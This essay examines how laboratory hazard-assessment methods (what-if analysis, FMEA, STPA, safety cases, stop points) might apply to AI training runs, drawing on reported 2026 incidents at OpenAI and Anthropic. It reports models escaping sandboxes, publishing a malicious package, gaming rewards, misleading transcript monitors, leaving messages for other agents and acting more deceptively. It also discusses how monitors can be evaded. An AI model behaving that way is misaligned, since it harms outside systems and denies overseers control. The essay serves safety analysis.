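After the July incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. For two weeks, it also paused RL training of models intended for release, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown that they were urgent.

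The most useful change may be a new rule for pausing work. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the responders had wanted a reason to stop. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. OpenAI says the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but that is a test on an incident its designers had already studied.

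OpenAI's condition for ending the September pause was vaguer. It said it would resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the condition. It did test its defences before resuming. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models look for ways out. Some of them escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The company said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is encouraging, but the search turned up several unknown flaws in 11 days, and it doesn't show how many remain.

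Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of outside testers:

1. Check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.
2. Have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
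3. Confirm that each task is solvable.
4. State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
5. Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

This is effectively a pre-experiment review, though an unusual one because the model under test helps to inspect its own container. It would have caught the open connection. External evaluations and most of the RL training have resumed under these rules, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

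Anthropic had tried something similar before the incidents came to light. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and required each repaired environment to pass a new check. But people sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Automatic monitors can make the same mistake if they rely on a model's own explanation, much as a reviewer can by reading only the applicant's form. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, those that can block an action during a run caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads transcripts afterwards, missed the malicious package case because the model had written that its environment was simulated.

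AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding monitoring during runs and checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route.

### How much outsiders have checked

METR's investigation at OpenAI was independent but narrow. Three investigators spent six days on site. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and METR says that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's response or its planned fixes. The investigators also had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

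The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants such investigations to go further and establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address those causes, work that could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week investigation, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also plans a review by METR. Having METR examine all three cases would make them easier to compare, but anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed in all of them.

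On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so the incidents it has described in detail are probably a small share of the total.

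## How far these methods suit exploratory machine learning

After the 2026 incidents, AI developers adopted measures familiar to chemists, such as checks before a run, limits on what an experiment can reach and rules about when to stop. This is only weak evidence that hazard assessment carries over to machine learning, because people under pressure tend to borrow whatever methods are available. Borrowed methods can fit badly, as American regulators found when they applied factory rules to laboratories.

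### The case for borrowing and the case against

Exploratory machine learning resembles laboratory research in important ways. The experiments keep changing, so nobody can write an SOP for most of them, and the people running them make many of the safety decisions themselves. Small changes can also have large effects. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was adding notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had picked up the habit from other tasks whose instructions did mention one.

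Hazard assessment can suit exploratory machine learning even though most runs harm nobody. Most chemistry harms nobody either, and laboratories deal with this by matching the amount of review to the hazard.

Volume is a harder problem. If a team starts 5,000 runs a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing every run would occupy about 100 people full time. But many of those runs are the same experiment with slightly different settings, and one assessment could cover all of them while they stay within approved limits. If 1% of the runs fell outside those limits, reviewing them would take one person about a day. This works only if there are few enough different experiments to assess. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments (tasks with their tools and scoring) faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one the systems flagged.

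Harm from machine learning can also spread far beyond the building. Chemists rarely face this problem, but biologists do, so they choose containment before they know how dangerous an agent is.

The most serious objection to using these methods in machine learning is that the hazard comes from the model's behaviour. A chemist can look up benzene, but no data sheet describes how a new model will act. A biologist may also work with an unknown virus, but the virus doesn't change in response to the safety cabinet. In reinforcement learning, a control can alter the hazard. If training penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it, training may favour behaviour that the monitor misses. Anthropic modified one of its monitors for this reason. For a similar reason, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, advises against showing a model's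 step-by-step reasoning to automatic graders, since the model could learn to evade people who monitor that reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

A machine-learning team has to assess its controls as well as its experiment. This makes the assessment harder, but it isn't a reason to skip it.

### Safety engineering applied to machine learning

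Rismani and colleagues have examined two engineering methods for this purpose. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst divides a system into components, or a process into steps, and asks how each could fail. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says the analyst then rates each failure's severity, likelihood and chance of detection to get a "risk priority number". Analysts usually multiply the three scores, so FMEA has the same fault as the risk matrix, in that failures of very different severity can get the same rating. Scores of 9, 2 and 4 give 72, and so do scores of 3, 6 and 4, although the first failure's severity score is three times as high.

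In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst maps who or what gives each command and what feedback they get, then looks for unsafe control actions. A command such as "stop the run" might lead to harm if nobody gives it, or if someone gives it too late or lifts it too soon. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani et al., 2022) points out that STPA does not focus on reliability, failures or likelihood.

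STPA suits AI agents better than FMEA does, because harm can occur even when every component works as designed. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's alert worked and reached the right staff, but nobody gave the command to stop. An analyst using STPA might have asked beforehand what would make responders hold back, although that question is much easier to think of in hindsight.

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues carried out three FMEA and three STPA analyses of the development of text-to-image models. FMEA produced a list of possible failures with priority numbers, and STPA produced a list of unsafe control actions, each with safety requirements to prevent it. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented on drafts. That is little time relative to a major training run, but far too much for an experiment that takes an afternoon. Because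 one person led all six analyses, the study doesn't show whether another analyst would have found the same hazards.

Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). They concluded that the techniques would "certainly not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks from AI, but that companies should still take the easy step of learning from other industries. They also warned that a company expecting financial trouble might be tempted to cut its safety work.

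*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that gives the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. People writing a safety case have to argue that their precautions are enough, rather than just confirm on a checklist that they have taken them, and critics can challenge particular steps in the argument.

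*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how demanding this can be. In debate training, AI systems argue against each other about an answer, and a judge rewards the better argument. To show that the resulting system is safe, a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has come close to a global equilibrium, where neither side could do much better by arguing differently.
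2. Near such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. While people use the system and training continues, the error rate stays below a limit, ε.
4. Errors at rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on what the system can do. If ε is 1 in 10,000, a system that takes a million actions makes up to about 100 mistakes. That may be fine for drafting reports but intolerable for running code on the internet, where a single action could cause serious harm. The argument also assumes that the human judgments used in training reward correct answers reliably enough.

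In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the field of safety assurance, aim to rethink the foundations of AI safety cases. They describe a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument fits a training run poorly because the system keeps changing, and the case would need revising throughout the run.

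### What-if questions and risk ratings

What-if analysis needs no frequency data or detailed drawings, so it suits new machine-learning experiments well. A machine-learning team can also often simulate a failure and observe the result, whereas a chemist who asks what would happen if the cooling failed usually has to calculate the answer. Anthropic's alignment assessment describes a new test that recreates one of the faults behind the company's incidents by giving the model a misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution.

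A model may behave differently if it recognises the test, which makes the result less reliable. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block a run.

Risk matrices are the least useful of the tools, for the same reasons as in any new experiment. Verbal ratings can hide the size of a risk even without a grid. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic changed its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A reader can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or grew a hundredfold. Counts such as "six break-ins in 141,006 runs" are more informative, provided someone has searched all the runs.

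### Capability thresholds as hazard bands

AI companies already use something like control banding. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* groups models by what they can do. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Twelve companies had safety policies when METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

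The CB Nanotool gives an unknown property most of the points it would give a dangerous one. OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2026, when it required its strictest security for its Astra models based on only preliminary evidence that they might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

The thresholds measure only capability. A user of the CB Nanotool scores how dangerous a material is and how much of it could reach someone. For an AI agent, the equivalent of exposure is what the agent can reach, such as the internet, other agents or stored passwords. Under the High threshold, a model that nobody plans to deploy needs no safeguards, even if researchers give it powerful tools. OpenAI never intended to release the most persistent model in the July incident. It has since said it needs an approach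 that goes beyond the current framework.

The criteria for choosing which capabilities to track also leave a gap. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests did not meet all the criteria, so OpenAI made them subjects for research instead. Agents working for days and getting around controls were central to what went wrong in 2026. A hazard that nobody can yet measure needs a cautious default, but leaving it out of the bands means it is treated less cautiously.

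A band also protects people only if someone applies its controls everywhere. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons were off for eleven months in conversations with contractors.

### Checkpoints as stop points

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. If something goes wrong, they can return to an earlier one, which a chemist can't do with a reaction. After Anthropic found the notes to "the reviewer" and other signs that the model was gaming its rewards, it discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behaviour. Returning to a checkpoint repairs only the model, so it doesn't retrieve stolen data or remove a malicious package from someone else's computer.

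A record of uneventful checkpoints is also weaker evidence than a record of uneventful chemical trials. The usual calculation assumes that the chance of an accident stays the same across trials, but RL makes rewarded behaviour more common. Suppose a trick for fooling the scorer appears in one attempt in 10,000, and training doubles its odds between checkpoints. After ten checkpoints, it will appear in about 9% of attempts. Researchers therefore have to measure the rate again at every checkpoint, even if the plan has not changed.

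Stop points during a run have to work quickly. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects something concerning, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A pause could therefore take an hour, about as long as Claude's malicious package was online. Actual responses can be quicker. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

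Anthropic's new monitor is quicker still. It blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, so it works more like an automatic shut-off valve than an alarm. It can stop only the behaviour it detects, so the slower review of whole transcripts is still necessary.

### New tools, data and autonomy

The case for reassessing an experiment after a change is at least as strong in exploratory machine learning as in chemistry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for a long time. When a limited number of employees used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. The earlier tests had presumably been adequate for models that worked for shorter periods,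 so extra autonomy should count as a change even when the tools stay the same.

European rules already include a similar requirement for released models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. Research runs change much more often than released models, so such a requirement is more important for them.

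### Whether small models predict large ones

Staged training makes sense only if early stages are informative about later ones. OpenAI relied on this assumption in August, when it held back its largest planned RL run while it ran smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

Small training runs can predict some properties of larger ones. Language models usually improve fairly smoothly at predicting text as developers add data and computing power, so developers can fit a curve to results from small runs and extend it. The standard measure is perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model that gives the correct next word a typical probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, together with other tests, to set industry-wide capability thresholds (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence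 to preserve human control* (2026)).

Perplexity doesn't measure everything that matters for safety. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could also behave very differently when they have tools.

Evidence on behaviour is mixed. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before the training, and several released models, did nothing as severe. This suggests that a modest experiment can expose a cause of dangerous behaviour before anyone repeats the mistake in a larger run, although Anthropic already knew what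 kind of behaviour it was looking for.

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go ahead without permission. So a good result for one model didn't carry over to the next. OpenAI did catch the problem by testing the new model directly, and cancelled its release. Anthropic's pre-release tests, however, did not reveal how severely misaligned the models involved in its incidents were. In a study of automated alignment research, Anthropic also notes that it did not test whether improvements last after extensive further RL.

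None of these cleanly compares small and large models. A better test would train models of several sizes in the same environments and compare how often each kind of misbehaviour appeared. Even then, small pilots would miss rare events. If a model breaks out in one run in 23,500, as in Anthropic's records, a pilot of 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of including at least one case. Small runs are good for finding common problems and equipment faults, but developers still have to test the large model for everything else.

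### A run that gives a model web search for the first time

Suppose a research group has a model that answers factual questions from memory, and wants to use RL to teach it to search the web. The group has 2,000 questions, and each attempt may use up to 20 searches.

The most effective control is to remove live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models without it. The group therefore gives its model a search service over a stored copy of web pages. A researcher fills in a short screening form, and a colleague who didn't design the run reads it.

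| Screening question | Answer | What the group does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the run add a tool, data source or freedom that no assessed run has had? | Yes, web search | Carries out a full assessment |
| What can the model reach? | The stored pages, through the search service | Tests from inside the sandbox that no other connection works |
| What earns a reward? | An answer that matches the answer key | Keeps the key and the scorer on a separate system |
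| Can the model solve every task with the permitted tools? | Unknown for 300 questions | Leaves those 300 out until someone has checked them |
| What is the worst plausible harm? | An agent escapes through the search service and attacks another system | Plans for the sandbox to fail, and monitors the run live |
| What does nobody know yet? | How often the model will misuse search | Runs 1,000 attempts before training on any |

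The fourth question matters because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. The group then discusses five what-if questions.

| What if... | What could happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| the search service fetches a live page? | The model gains a route to the internet | Give the service no outside connection, and try to break it before the run |
| a stored page contains instructions to AI agents? | The model follows them instead of doing the task | Plant harmless examples in the pilot and see what the model does |
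| the stored pages include the answers to the questions? | The model learns to find the answers without doing the research | Remove those pages, and investigate any sudden rise in scores |
| the search service saves what agents type? | Agents leave messages for one another, as they did in July | Keep each attempt separate, and save nothing that another attempt can read |
| an alert arrives at 3 a.m. and nobody responds? | The run continues unsupervised | Pause the run automatically after 15 minutes |

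The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines also call for trying to break every service a model could access during training, such as an internet cache. An analyst who thought of stored pages as harmless data could easily leave the cache out of the assessment.

The group sets two stop points before the run. One halts the whole run if any attempt contacts a system outside the sandbox. The run can restart only after the group has found the cause and someone outside the group has approved the restart.

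The other is a measurement. At each checkpoint, a monitor examines 1,000 attempts for signs that the model is searching for the answer key or the scorer. In the pilot this happened about once in 1,000 attempts, so the group decides to halt the run if the monitor finds four or more cases. If the true rate rises to 1%, there is a 99% chance of a halt at the next checkpoint. If it stays at 0.1%, the chance of an unnecessary halt is about 2% at each checkpoint, or 17% over ten. If a trick started in one in 10,000 attempts and its rate doubled at each checkpoint, the run would almost certainly halt before the rate reached 2%. These figures assume that the monitor reliably recognises the behaviour.

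Three kinds of change would require a new review:

- Tools: the model gets live pages, or can also run code or log in to accounts.
- Data: the group adds new questions, replaces the stored pages or changes the scorer.
- Autonomy: attempts may use far more than 20 searches, or the group switches to a more capable model.

The group can change the order of the questions or repeat the run with a different random seed without asking anyone. Filling in the form and discussing the questions might take an afternoon. The resulting assessment would cover every attempt in the run, but it would not guarantee that the group had thought of the right questions.

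### What developers must do and what they have proposed

The law requires very little of this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. Its risk processes apply to released models and to some internal use where a model might get around oversight. On that reading, neither law generally requires a hazard assessment before a research run.

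OpenAI's September guidelines would go much further. They say that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier RL run, and treat a full safety case as an aspiration. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how review would work:

1. The training team writes its safety argument, which covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
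2. A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
5. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, a prepared plan pauses every affected run.

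The dissent report resembles the "red team" that Ord and colleagues recommended for particle colliders, and the individual vetoes give reviewers the power that the safety office at Texas Tech lacked. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, an internal advisory group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leaders can reject. The people with vetoes still work for the company and are responsible for its progress, so outside scrutiny matters too. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the argument, but they cover only RL training, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

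OpenAI said in September that it was putting the guidelines into practice. In November, it said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment of released models and some internal use | Required by California and EU law, as OpenAI describes its obligations |
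| Safeguards during development for models at the Critical threshold | Required by OpenAI's own policy |
| Safety review between research, internal use and release | Required by OpenAI's own policy |
| Frontier training without live internet access | Practised by OpenAI |
| A monitor that blocks attempts to escape and ends the task | Practised by Anthropic in its internal evaluations |
| A dissent report and a veto for each senior reviewer | Recommended in OpenAI's guidelines, which it is putting into practice |
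| Shared capability thresholds for the whole industry | Proposed by OpenAI |
| Mandatory national safety requirements | Proposed by OpenAI |

The last two proposals would need the agreement of competitors or governments. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's case for national regulation. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before each new capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

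Competition is the main argument for common rules. OpenAI says its September pause was costly and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and says no safety incident prompted the delay. A university chemist who stops to reassess a reaction may lose a publication to a rival, but an AI company that stops could lose far more, and its safety reviewers will know this when they decide whether a run can continue.
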